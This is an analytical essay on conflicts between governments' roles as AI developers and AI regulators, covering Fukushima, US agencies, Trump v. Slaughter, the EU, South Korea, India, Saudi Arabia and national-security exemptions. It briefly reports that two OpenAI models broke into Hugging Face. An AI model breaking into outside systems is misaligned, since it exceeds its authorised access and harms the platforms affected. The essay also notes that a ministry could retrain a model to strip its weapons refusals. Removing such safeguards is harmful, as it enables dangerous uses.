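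On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 meters. Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, with the power to demand documents. In its July 2012 report, the inquiry called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the nuclear regulator, NISA, had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power, but had not made TEPCO act. NISA also knew of measures that American regulators had ordered after the September 11 attacks to keep reactors cool in an emergency, but did not pass them on to the utilities. The inquiry thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

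Japan had already promised to keep nuclear regulation separate from promotion. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty on civilian nuclear plants, requires each member to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It also requires "an effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Japan maintained that NISA met this standard because it was a distinct agency within the ministry. The treaty relies on governments reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties, so a country could interpret "effective" loosely for years.

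The new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for fixed terms with parliament's consent, and its staff are in principle barred from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 it refused a reactor restart for the first time under the new rules, because it could not rule out an active fault under Tsuruga 2.

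### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, resembled a government shareholder more closely than either nuclear regulator did. From 1982 it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and inspected the rigs. In 2008 it brought in about $23 billion. On April 20, 2010, a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. The presidential commission on the disaster concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that the pursuit of revenue had long taken priority over safety, and that funding and expertise for inspections had not kept up as drilling moved into deeper water.

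By October 2011 the department had split leasing, safety and revenue collection among three separate offices. The leasing and safety offices still reported to the same assistant secretary, so the reform failed the third test. The commission had wanted a safety authority whose director would serve a fixed term lasting beyond one administration, but Congress never created it. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety office's internal restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses.

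### What the cases prove

Two of these agencies are famous because of disasters, and nobody holds inquiries into combined agencies that had no accident. Operators' choices also mattered a great deal. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 meters was possible, but gave NISA that figure only four days before the tsunami. An independent regulator might not have received the figure any sooner, although it would have had more reason to ask for it.

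In 1956 the AEC's experts identified a specific gap in the safety case, and in 2006 NISA learned of a specific danger. Both agencies had the authority to demand an answer and an institutional reason not to. These cases are good evidence that combining the roles makes regulators more lenient, but weaker evidence that the leniency caused the disasters, because a strict regulator can also miss things.

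Separating regulation from promotion did not reliably solve the problem. The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown in March 1979, four years after the NRC opened. The presidential inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new agency. This is unsurprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. Japan's reform went further and appears to have worked better, but any regulator would probably have become stricter after Fukushima, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the new structure.

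Broader comparisons also suggest that independence helps, but they don't settle the question. Among competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, the more formally independent ones do better work, but so do those with more staff and wider powers. A separate AI regulator with twenty employees and no right to inspect a model would probably achieve less than a well-equipped office inside a ministry with a conflict of interest.

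### What separation costs

When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, it gave the national laboratories and their technical staff to the new development agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to build up its own research office and pay the development agency's laboratories to do much of its research. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them already work for developers. If the ministry that trains the national model also owns the government's best computers, the regulator might have to borrow them, which would give the ministry a say in what the regulator can test.

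Independent regulators can also be slow, and delay also harms people. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident and had restarted only 14 by the end of 2024. Courts and local governments caused part of the delay, but meanwhile the country polluted its air by burning more imported coal and gas. A regulator that holds up a useful medical model for a year may likewise cause deaths that no inquiry will count.

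The democratic objection is harder to answer. Voters can't remove a commissioner with a seven-year term the way they can remove a government. Hanretty and Koop note that politicians may even like independent agencies because they can blame the agencies for unpopular decisions. Clear responsibility can also improve safety. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny inquiry recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss at will, partly because nobody was clearly in charge.

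These are good reasons for parliaments to write a regulator's duties into law, question its head in public and let courts review its decisions, but weaker reasons for putting the regulator under a minister who also runs the developer. That minister has a motive to hide problems from voters and the means to do it, which is why the fifth test matters here.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In the United States, the democratic objection is now constitutional law for most federal regulators. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, on June 29 in *Trump v. Slaughter*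 (2026). It held that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case on which independent agencies had relied.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. He wrote that the people then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for companies, decides cases against them or sues them. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887.

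A federal AI regulator that could block a model or fine its developer would clearly be using executive power, so Congress probably cannot protect its head from dismissal. The NRC's commissioners have the same statutory protection that Slaughter had, and it is now unlikely to survive a challenge. Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, before the ruling. The ruling also affects the third test, because even if Congress puts an AI regulator and a federal developer in different departments, both will report to the president, who can dismiss the head of either.

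The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, because central banking has a "distinct historical tradition" going back to the early republic. A new AI agency could not claim such a history. On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove, but *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision as a narrow one about her right to argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that the main ruling may also affect officials below agency heads and even civil-service protections, which would matter to a government scientist whose test results embarrass the White House.

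The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum before a commission can act, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. Whether either rule would make AI safer depends on what happens when the commission cannot act. If a model needs a license before release, a commission without a quorum cannot approve a dangerous one. But if developers may release models unless the commission objects, it could not stop them without a quorum, and a president could remove the quorum by dismissing members and not replacing them.

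An evaluator may have the best chance of being independent of the president. The Supreme Court said that Congress may still create independent agencies to assist with its own work, and that powers of "an investigative and informative nature" may count as such assistance. A body that tested federal AI models and reported to Congress could therefore have a head whom the president cannot dismiss. The Government Accountability Office already has such a head, the comptroller general, who serves a fifteen-year term. But the Court also treated investigations of companies as executive power when their purpose is to enforce the law against those companies. A congressional evaluator could probably publish a finding that a government model was unsafe, but an official whom the president can fire would have to order the model's withdrawal.

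## Ministries and offices that fund models and enforce AI rules: the EU, South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia

In the European Union, South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia, the body that makes or enforces AI rules also funds AI models or has built one. None of these bodies passes all five tests of independence. None of the four jurisdictions has protected the head of an AI regulator against dismissal, although no court ruling like *Trump v. Slaughter* prevents them from doing so.

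### The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital-policy department, and has no separate board or legal personality. The Commission appoints its director, who is a civil servant, and can move the director to another post. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units, including one for AI safety, one for regulation and compliance, one for coordinating innovation policy, and one for promoting excellence in AI and robotics. The Office also coordinates the EU's AI Factories, which give developers access to public supercomputers.

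The EU plans to spend far more on building AI than on supervising it. The AI Office had €46.5 million in funding, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training frontier models, though companies would supply much of the money. Later that year it promised a separate initiative to help European developers reach the frontier. OpenEuroLLM, a family of open models, has a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from an EU program. The EU holds no shares in OpenEuroLLM, so its secondary interest there is mainly political. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the AI Office, is also responsible for "tech sovereignty".

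The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's power to fine their providers, took effect on August 2, 2026. A provider under investigation can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

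The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In one incident, two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Office has yet to face a hard case involving a developer that the EU funds.

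#### The duty that applies only to national authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Act places no such duty on the AI Office. The EU treaties do require the Commission as a whole to be independent of governments and companies. This helps protect the AI Office from a national minister who wants to shield a domestic developer, but not from the Commission's own industrial policy.

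In practice, the contrast favors the member states less. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their single contact points for AI supervision, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A duty to be impartial has little effect if a government has not set up the authority that must follow it.

On May 7, 2026, the EU's institutions reached a political agreement on the "omnibus", a package of amendments that postponed the rules for most high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. Christoph notes that the bill also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. If an EU-funded consortium turned its model into a chatbot, supervision of the chatbot would then move from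 a national authority, which Article 70 requires to be independent, to an office inside the institution that funded the model. There is a good practical reason for the change, since one expert team can examine the model and the product together, but the Article 70 requirement would no longer apply.

#### If an EU-funded model broke the rules

Suppose a consortium like OpenEuroLLM trained a much larger model on JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run on the whole machine would pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days, and a run on a tenth of it would take four months. The consortium would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the heavier duties, including testing. Suppose the consortium released the model without proper tests, and users found that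 it gave real help with cyberattacks.

The AI Office could demand the test records and then evaluate the model with outside experts. If it confirmed the breach, the Commission could fine the consortium and order it to fix or withdraw the model. The maximum fine for a consortium with little turnover would be €15 million, almost three-quarters of the EU's contribution to OpenEuroLLM. The commissioners would decide together, on a proposal from the commissioner whose department had promoted the project.

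The easiest way to be lenient would be to delay. The Office could keep asking questions, or the Commission could accept vague commitments and close the case. The consortium could challenge a fine in the EU's courts, but a member of the public would find it very hard to challenge the Commission's failure to impose one. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, and whistleblowers and companies that build on the model can complain, but none of them can force the Commission to impose a penalty.

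The Commission would also have reasons to be strict. It could threaten to stop the grant, which it cannot do to OpenAI. American officials already accuse the EU of using its digital rules against American companies, and sparing a European project would make that accusation much easier to believe. Leniency therefore seems most likely for a breach that attracts little attention in a model few people use.

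### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has the clearest dual role of the four. It chooses which companies receive public support for national models, and it plans to become a shareholder in a frontier developer. It also enforces the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. The Act both promotes and regulates AI. Under an amendment in effect since July, public bodies are asked to consider AI products first when making purchases, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

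#### The money and the teams

The ministry began its competition in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models (Nam, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026). In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, then changed the rules to admit the start-up Motif Technologies, which it eliminated in August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and each is receiving about 1,000 advanced chips for the second half of 2026. The ministry valued that support at roughly 40 billion won (US$30 million) per team (안, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, 2026). It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026).

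A much larger program is due to start the following month. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (US$3.5 billion) in shares of a venture that would build a frontier model, as Nam reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest for training data. Private companies would have to match the government's investment. The ministry chose shares over grants partly so that the public could receive some of the returns.

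The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that the ministry had first meant to give the frontier project to the two finalists. Giving ten thousand chips to so few companies would have looked like favoritism, so the ministry opened the project to new applicants and replaced grants with equity, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The open call makes the choice of companies fairer, but the shares will give the ministry a financial interest in the success of a company it will also have to regulate.

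#### The Motif complaint

Motif's objection to its elimination is the closest thing to a documented complaint of favoritism in any of the four jurisdictions. Motif finished last overall even though its model had the highest score of the four, 47, on an international performance index. LG AI Research's model scored 31, SK Telecom's 35 and Upstage's 37. It asked for detailed scores and the reasons for the experts' judgments, as Lee reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026), but the ministry declined to publish them, citing possible harm to the companies. A ministry agency dismissed the objection on September 10, with an explanation to follow, according to 김 (2026) in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*.

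The scoring arithmetic can explain the result without favoritism. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points. If the ministry divided each index score by four, Motif's 47 became 11.75 and LG's 31 became 7.75, so a lead of 16 points shrank to 4. The gap between the best and worst teams was 2.4 points in the expert scores and 5 points in the user scores, which together could outweigh Motif's lead. The ministry also screened the public testers for conflicts of interest and excluded some of them.

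Still, outsiders cannot check the experts' scores. This matters because Bae headed LG AI Research until he joined the government in 2025, and the lab's model had the lowest index score of the four. No evidence has emerged that he influenced the result. A former job is a weaker tie than a shareholding, but the ministry could greatly reduce suspicion by publishing the scores.

#### Enforcement

The ministry has suspended investigations and fines under the AI Basic Act for at least a year, until January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$22,000. In December the country's main employers' federation asked for a longer suspension because the ministry had not settled the detailed standards, according to *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026). Start-ups also want more time, and in a survey of 101 of them presented in January, only 2% had a compliance plan and were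 preparing to follow it. The suspension is poor evidence of favoritism toward the national-model teams because it helps every other company as well.

The frontier project will change the ministry's incentives. The Act's safety duties for the most powerful models apply from 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If each of the 10,000 new chips sustained 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach that total in about 77 days. The state's venture could therefore be one of the first Korean developers subject to those duties, and it would report its risk assessments to the ministry that had invested in it. A 10% fall in the value of a 4.7 trillion won stake would cost the state 470 billion won, more than 15,000 times the largest fine, so the fine is too small to worry a shareholder. The conflict of interest matters more when the ministry decides whether to order the venture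 to correct a dangerous model, or whether to ask parliament for stronger penalties.

South Korea's handling of SK Telecom is more encouraging. In July 2025 the science ministry blamed the company for a huge leak of customer data and told it to let customers leave without a cancellation fee. In August the ministry chose SK Telecom for the model competition. That same month the Personal Information Protection Commission, a separate body whose members serve fixed terms, fined it 134.8 billion won, about 4,500 times the AI Basic Act's maximum fine. So both bodies were willing to confront a national champion, but neither owned any of it, and the leak was already a public scandal.

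### India's IT ministry

India's Ministry of Electronics and IT (MeitY) runs the IndiaAI Mission and wrote the country's AI governance guidelines. According to an essay in Modern Diplomacy, giving grants without taking shares leaves the ministry "at arm's length" from any state-owned operator.

The essay is right that the government has no financial stake in Sarvam AI. A safety order against the company would cost the government nothing as an investor, and the government can fund several developers and let one fail. But the Mission's budget, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, includes 1,942.5 crore (19.425 billion) rupees for financing start-ups. If the ministry paid out some of that in return for shares, it would acquire a financial stake.

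The state has close ties to some of the models it supports with grants. The Mission's largest award to a single model project, about 988 crore rupees, went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The institute is a public university, so the state can be closely involved without owning shares. Funding and regulation are also not at arm's length, because one ministry does both. A senior ministry official has led the Mission, which includes India's AI Safety Institute, the body that is supposed to develop tests and standards. An evaluator there who found a serious flaw in Sarvam's model would be criticizing a project supported by the same program.

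The Mission's budget of 10,372 crore rupees included 4,563 crore for computing and 20.46 crore, about 0.2% of the total, for "safe and trusted AI". Safety research is cheaper than buying chips, but this is still very little. The budget fits a criticism that the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury made of sovereign AI programs at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign AI Demands More Than Just Data Centers and Chips* (2026), she said that they often neglect spending on privacy, security and responsible use.

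The guidelines, published in November 2025, are voluntary and rely mostly on existing laws. They propose a group to coordinate ministries and a committee of experts to advise it, but no independent regulator. MeitY does have legal powers over online platforms. On March 1, 2024, it advised platforms to get government permission before releasing untested AI models to Indian users. After start-ups protested, a minister said this applied only to large platforms. The ministry dropped the requirement on March 15, eight days after the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission.

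The episode shows that MeitY cares about India's start-ups, but the ministry would probably care about them even if it funded none. Regulators often spare small companies, and the original advisory was vague enough to deserve much of the criticism. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the ministry was protecting companies it was about to fund.

### Saudi Arabia's data authority

Created by royal order in 2019, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) began as both developer and regulator. Its engineers built ALLaM, a family of Arabic language models, and released a version through IBM in 2024. That September, SDAIA began fully enforcing the Personal Data Protection Law. Language model developers collect enormous amounts of text, which usually includes names and other personal details. If someone had complained that ALLaM's training data broke the law, SDAIA would have had to investigate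 itself.

In May 2025 the Public Investment Fund launched HUMAIN, which took over ALLaM, and in August HUMAIN released a chatbot based on a 34-billion-parameter version of the model. The transfer partly separated development from enforcement, because SDAIA's investigators no longer have to judge their colleagues' work and now have a company to investigate. SDAIA can fine a private company up to 5 million riyals (US$1.3 million) for most breaches and double that for repeated ones. HUMAIN would probably count as a private company for this purpose, even though the state owns it.

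SDAIA and HUMAIN still share a chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister and chairs the Public Investment Fund. An SDAIA official who wanted to fine HUMAIN would be acting against a company chaired by the head of their own agency's board. This is a closer tie than in Japan, where the nuclear regulator was badly placed inside the industry ministry but did not share a chairman with TEPCO.

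SDAIA is both a regulator and the leader of the national strategy for data and AI, so HUMAIN's success counts toward its own goals. When the data law was written, the government expected to review after two years whether supervision should pass to the National Data Management Office. That would have changed little, because the office is part of SDAIA. Saudi Arabia has no general AI safety law, and SDAIA's principles on AI ethics are voluntary, so a dangerous model that handled personal data properly might not break any rule that SDAIA enforces.

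### Results of the five tests

| Test | European AI Office | South Korea: science ministry | India: IT ministry | Saudi Arabia: SDAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from removal | None; the director is a Commission official | None; the president can replace the minister | None; the prime minister can replace the minister | None; the king appoints and removes the head |
| Control of the budget | The Commission proposes it; the EU's lawmakers approve it | The government proposes it; parliament approves it | The government proposes it; parliament approves it | The government |
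| Superior separate from the developer's | No for EU programs; yes for models that member states fund | No | No | No; the crown prince chairs both |
| Power over state bodies | Yes, if they provide general-purpose models within the Act's scope | Partial; fines suspended until January 2027 | Little; the AI guidelines are voluntary | Some, under the data law |
| Publication without permission | No; the Commission controls it | No; the minister controls it | No; the minister controls it | No |

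The EU does best of the four, mainly because it has binding powers over models and national governments cannot give the Commission orders. Each law has exemptions for security or defense, and public bodies often face lighter penalties than companies.

No regulator in the four jurisdictions is proven to have treated a state-backed model leniently on safety. Motif's complaint concerned who should receive public support, and it did not establish favoritism. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the regulators are impartial, because they have had few chances to show favoritism. The EU's powers over models are four months old, South Korea has not started issuing fines, India's guidelines are not legally binding, and Saudi Arabia has no AI safety law to enforce.

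## National-security exemptions

Many AI laws contain a national-security exemption, which excludes military, defense or intelligence uses of AI. Even an independent regulator can therefore have no authority over a model that the law exempts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that such exemptions recur across its sample. The survey excluded military AI because governments often regulate it through unpublished rules, and outsiders can't tell whether such rules exist.

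When a government both develops and regulates AI models, a ministry that doesn't want its model tested can try to avoid testing by calling the model a security project. How easily this works depends on how the law defines the national-security exemption.

### Purpose, user, developer or type of system

An exemption by purpose covers any activity done for defense or national security, no matter who does it. It exempts a contractor who analyzes drone footage for the army, but not an army that uses AI to sort job applications. But outsiders often can't tell what a system is for, and its owner can quickly change its purpose.

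An exemption by user is easy to apply but very broad, because it covers everything a given body does, including its payroll. China comes close to exempting the whole state in this way. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025) found no existing or proposed Chinese rule that covered the government's own use of AI.

An exemption by developer covers whatever a particular institution builds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lack of authority over most government reactors was roughly this kind of exemption. Such an exemption would be riskier for AI because people can copy a model. A model from an exempt laboratory could end up in hospitals and schools even though no regulator ever had the right to examine it.

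A law can also exempt a type of system, such as weapons or classified networks, as the United States does. A definition by type is clearer than one by purpose, but the agency that owns a system usually decides whether it fits the definition.

### The EU's exemption, clause by clause

The EU AI Act's national-security exemption depends on the purpose of an AI system. *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, includes Article 2(3) and its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law. Recitals guide the courts but create no duties of their own.

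The first paragraph of Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched "in any event". The second excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third excludes systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there only for those purposes, as when a European army buys analysis produced by a system in America.

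The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exemption. Under Recital 24, the Act covers a system that its supplier offers for both a security purpose and a civilian one. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a company that sells a facial-recognition system for both law enforcement and national security. The company must comply with the Act, but an intelligence agency that uses the same product to gather intelligence is exempt.

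Armies can also use ordinary civilian products under the exemption, because Recital 24 covers the military use of a civilian system "with or without modification". The exemption depends on how a system is used, so the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* is too narrow in describing it as covering systems "exclusively designed" for security purposes.

Because the exemption in the final text applies "regardless of the type of entity", it covers private companies that develop military AI on their own initiative. ECNL (2022), a civil-society legal group, had complained that an early draft left this unclear. For the same reason, a state body is not exempt merely because it works in security. The Act covers police work, even when it concerns threats to public security, and the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

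Recital 24 bases the exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It also justifies the exemption for military AI on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for systems connected with lethal force.

#### When a military system goes civilian

If a police force borrows an army's surveillance system, even for a single riot, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the system complies. In its guidelines, the Commission expects them to check this beforehand. Developers of high-risk civilian systems have to record where their data came from and how the systems performed in tests. An army may have classified such records or never made them, which could make the check very hard.

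In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi says a check at that stage comes too late because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data and trained their models. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify answers that defense systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory". Both may be right, since a military standard can set strict requirements for how well a system works in the field without requiring that it treat suspects fairly.

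In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) think a repurposed military system would probably count as high-risk, and they ask what happens if nobody complies. A regulator could act only after learning that the transfer had taken place.

### Systems and models

An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot, built around one or more models. The second and third paragraphs of Article 2(3) exclude "AI systems" and do not mention models. Other exemptions in the same article, for scientific research and for development before release, cover "AI systems or AI models". The EU's lawmakers evidently exempted models where they meant to, so the natural reading is that the duties on general-purpose AI models still apply even if a customer is an army.

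Commentators who address the point mostly agree. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a software vendor's guide, treats the model duties as falling separately on the model's provider. Cheverton warns military readers that rules on general-purpose AI could limit the tools available to them even though their own uses are exempt. Neither source is a court ruling, and Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, says that many of the Act's most important provisions on general-purpose models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

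A government's best counterargument rests on the first paragraph of Article 2(3), which limits the whole Act, not just the rules on AI systems. The government could argue that an order to withdraw a model its intelligence service depends on would interfere with its power over national security. This argument seems persuasive for a model that only the intelligence service has, but weak for one that anybody can download.

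#### Models that never leave the building

A ministry might also train a model and keep it on its own servers. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) analyzes the same situation in private companies. The Act's duties on AI systems can begin when a developer first uses a system itself. Its duties on general-purpose models begin only when the developer places the model on the market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", for money or free of charge. Public authorities can be providers under the Act, but a defense ministry that shares its model with nobody is not obviously engaged in commercial activity.

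Recital 97 partly closes this gap. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds a model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. Models without systemic risk are excepted if they are used purely for internal processes that are not essential to serving outsiders and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo argues that the recital would often bring companies' in-house models under the Act.

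Putting an AI system into service can bring the model inside it under the EU AI Act's model rules, but the Act exempts exclusively military systems. A court would probably not let an exempt system trigger duties for its model, because that would largely undo the exemption. If so, a government could train a model far above the threshold for systemic risk, use it only for defense, and have no obligations to the AI Office. The model rules would apply only if the government shared the model with civilians.

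### One model, three agencies

Suppose a public research institute trains a general-purpose model with a government grant, using 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and offers it free to companies and public bodies. A tax office, a police force and the defense ministry each build systems on it. The institute is the model's provider, and its duties are the same whether or not the defense ministry uses the model.

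| Model or use | Within the AI Act? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Yes | Technical documentation, information for those who build on it, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Tax office: chatbot for taxpayers | Yes | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Tax office: deciding who gets a family benefit | Yes, as high-risk | Risk management, data quality, records and human oversight |
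| Police: judging the reliability of evidence | Yes, as high-risk | The same high-risk duties |
| Police: predicting crimes from personality profiles alone | Yes | None to meet, because the Act bans the practice |
| Defense ministry: analyzing intelligence | No | None under the Act |
| Defense ministry: screening civilian job applicants | Yes, as high-risk | The same high-risk duties |

The exemption depends on what a defense ministry is doing, so it covers some of the ministry's activities but not others. A tax office can't avoid the rules by building its fraud-scoring tool in-house, since the Commission's guidelines treat a public authority's own fraud-scoring system as one it has put into service. A product built on a harmless base model can still be harmful. *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the high-risk duties apply once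 someone builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system.

The training run was below the Act's 10²⁵ threshold. If the institute's next model used ten times as much compute, the heavier duties would apply too, including safety tests. Those tests might reveal a dangerous ability before any of the three agencies received the model, which is the main safety benefit of regulating models separately from their uses.

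But the defense ministry could then retrain its copy to answer questions about weapons that the original refuses. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, someone who turns a model into a new one probably becomes the provider of the result. The Commission has suggested a cutoff of one-third of the original training compute, here 10²⁴ operations, and removing refusals usually takes far less. Even above the cutoff, the ministry would have no provider obligations unless it placed the new version on the market. The AI Office could therefore examine the public version but not the altered one.

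### The Council of Europe and South Korea

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3(2) lets a country exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The draft of December 2023 had exempted only "essential" security interests, as Constantino and van der Linden note, but negotiators dropped that word. Unlike the EU Act, the treaty does not require that the purpose be exclusive, so a system that serves both the police and a spy agency could more easily fall outside the treaty than outside the Act. A separate clause excludes national defense altogether.

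Exempt activities must still respect international law, including human rights. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), an essay by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, finds the exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exemption. Someone wrongly targeted by a security agency using AI could still take the government to the European Court of Human Rights, but that court gives remedies to victims and does not test models before release.

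South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes AI developed and used solely for national defense or national security, as specified by presidential decree. On a strict reading, this exemption is narrower than the EU's, because it would not cover a civilian national model that the army later adopted. It is more permissive in two other ways. It exempts "artificial intelligence", which can include a model as well as a system, and the executive can change its scope by decree. The science ministry's planned frontier venture would start as a civilian project, so the Act should apply to it, though a purely military successor could be exempt from the start.

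### National security systems in the United States

American law exempts "national security systems", which are, roughly, government information systems that handle classified material or serve intelligence, military command or weapons. Routine administrative systems such as payroll do not count, so Pentagon ownership alone does not exempt a tool for processing expenses.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit, an agency must test the AI beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it and have people oversee it. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, so in the example above an American tax agency would have to follow them but a military intelligence unit would not.

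President Biden had written separate rules for the exempt area. The framework accompanying his October 2024 national security memorandum banned some uses, including any that would remove human involvement from a decision to use nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for other high-impact uses. The memorandum also gave the Commerce Department's testing center a role. Pistillo notes that the department was to look for capabilities including the ability to automate the development of other models.

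An agency's own chief AI officer could waive many of the framework's requirements, so even when fully in force, it relied largely on agencies to police themselves. Its present status is uncertain. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and told officials to review actions taken under it. He did not revoke the memorandum by name, and no public order withdrew it that year. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether security agencies still follow the framework.

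The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's duties on general-purpose models, including the base models underneath exempt systems. The closest US law is California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But a state can do little about a federal laboratory, because the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating the federal government.

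### Are the exemptions justified?

Governments need secrecy for some AI systems. The AI Act requires the developers of many high-risk systems to list them in a public database, and an army that did so would reveal potential targets to its enemies. Cheverton worries that even a register of the ordinary commercial models underneath military tools could help a hostile state. These are good reasons to limit who sees the results of a safety test, but much weaker reasons to have no outside test, since a government can give an inspector a security clearance.

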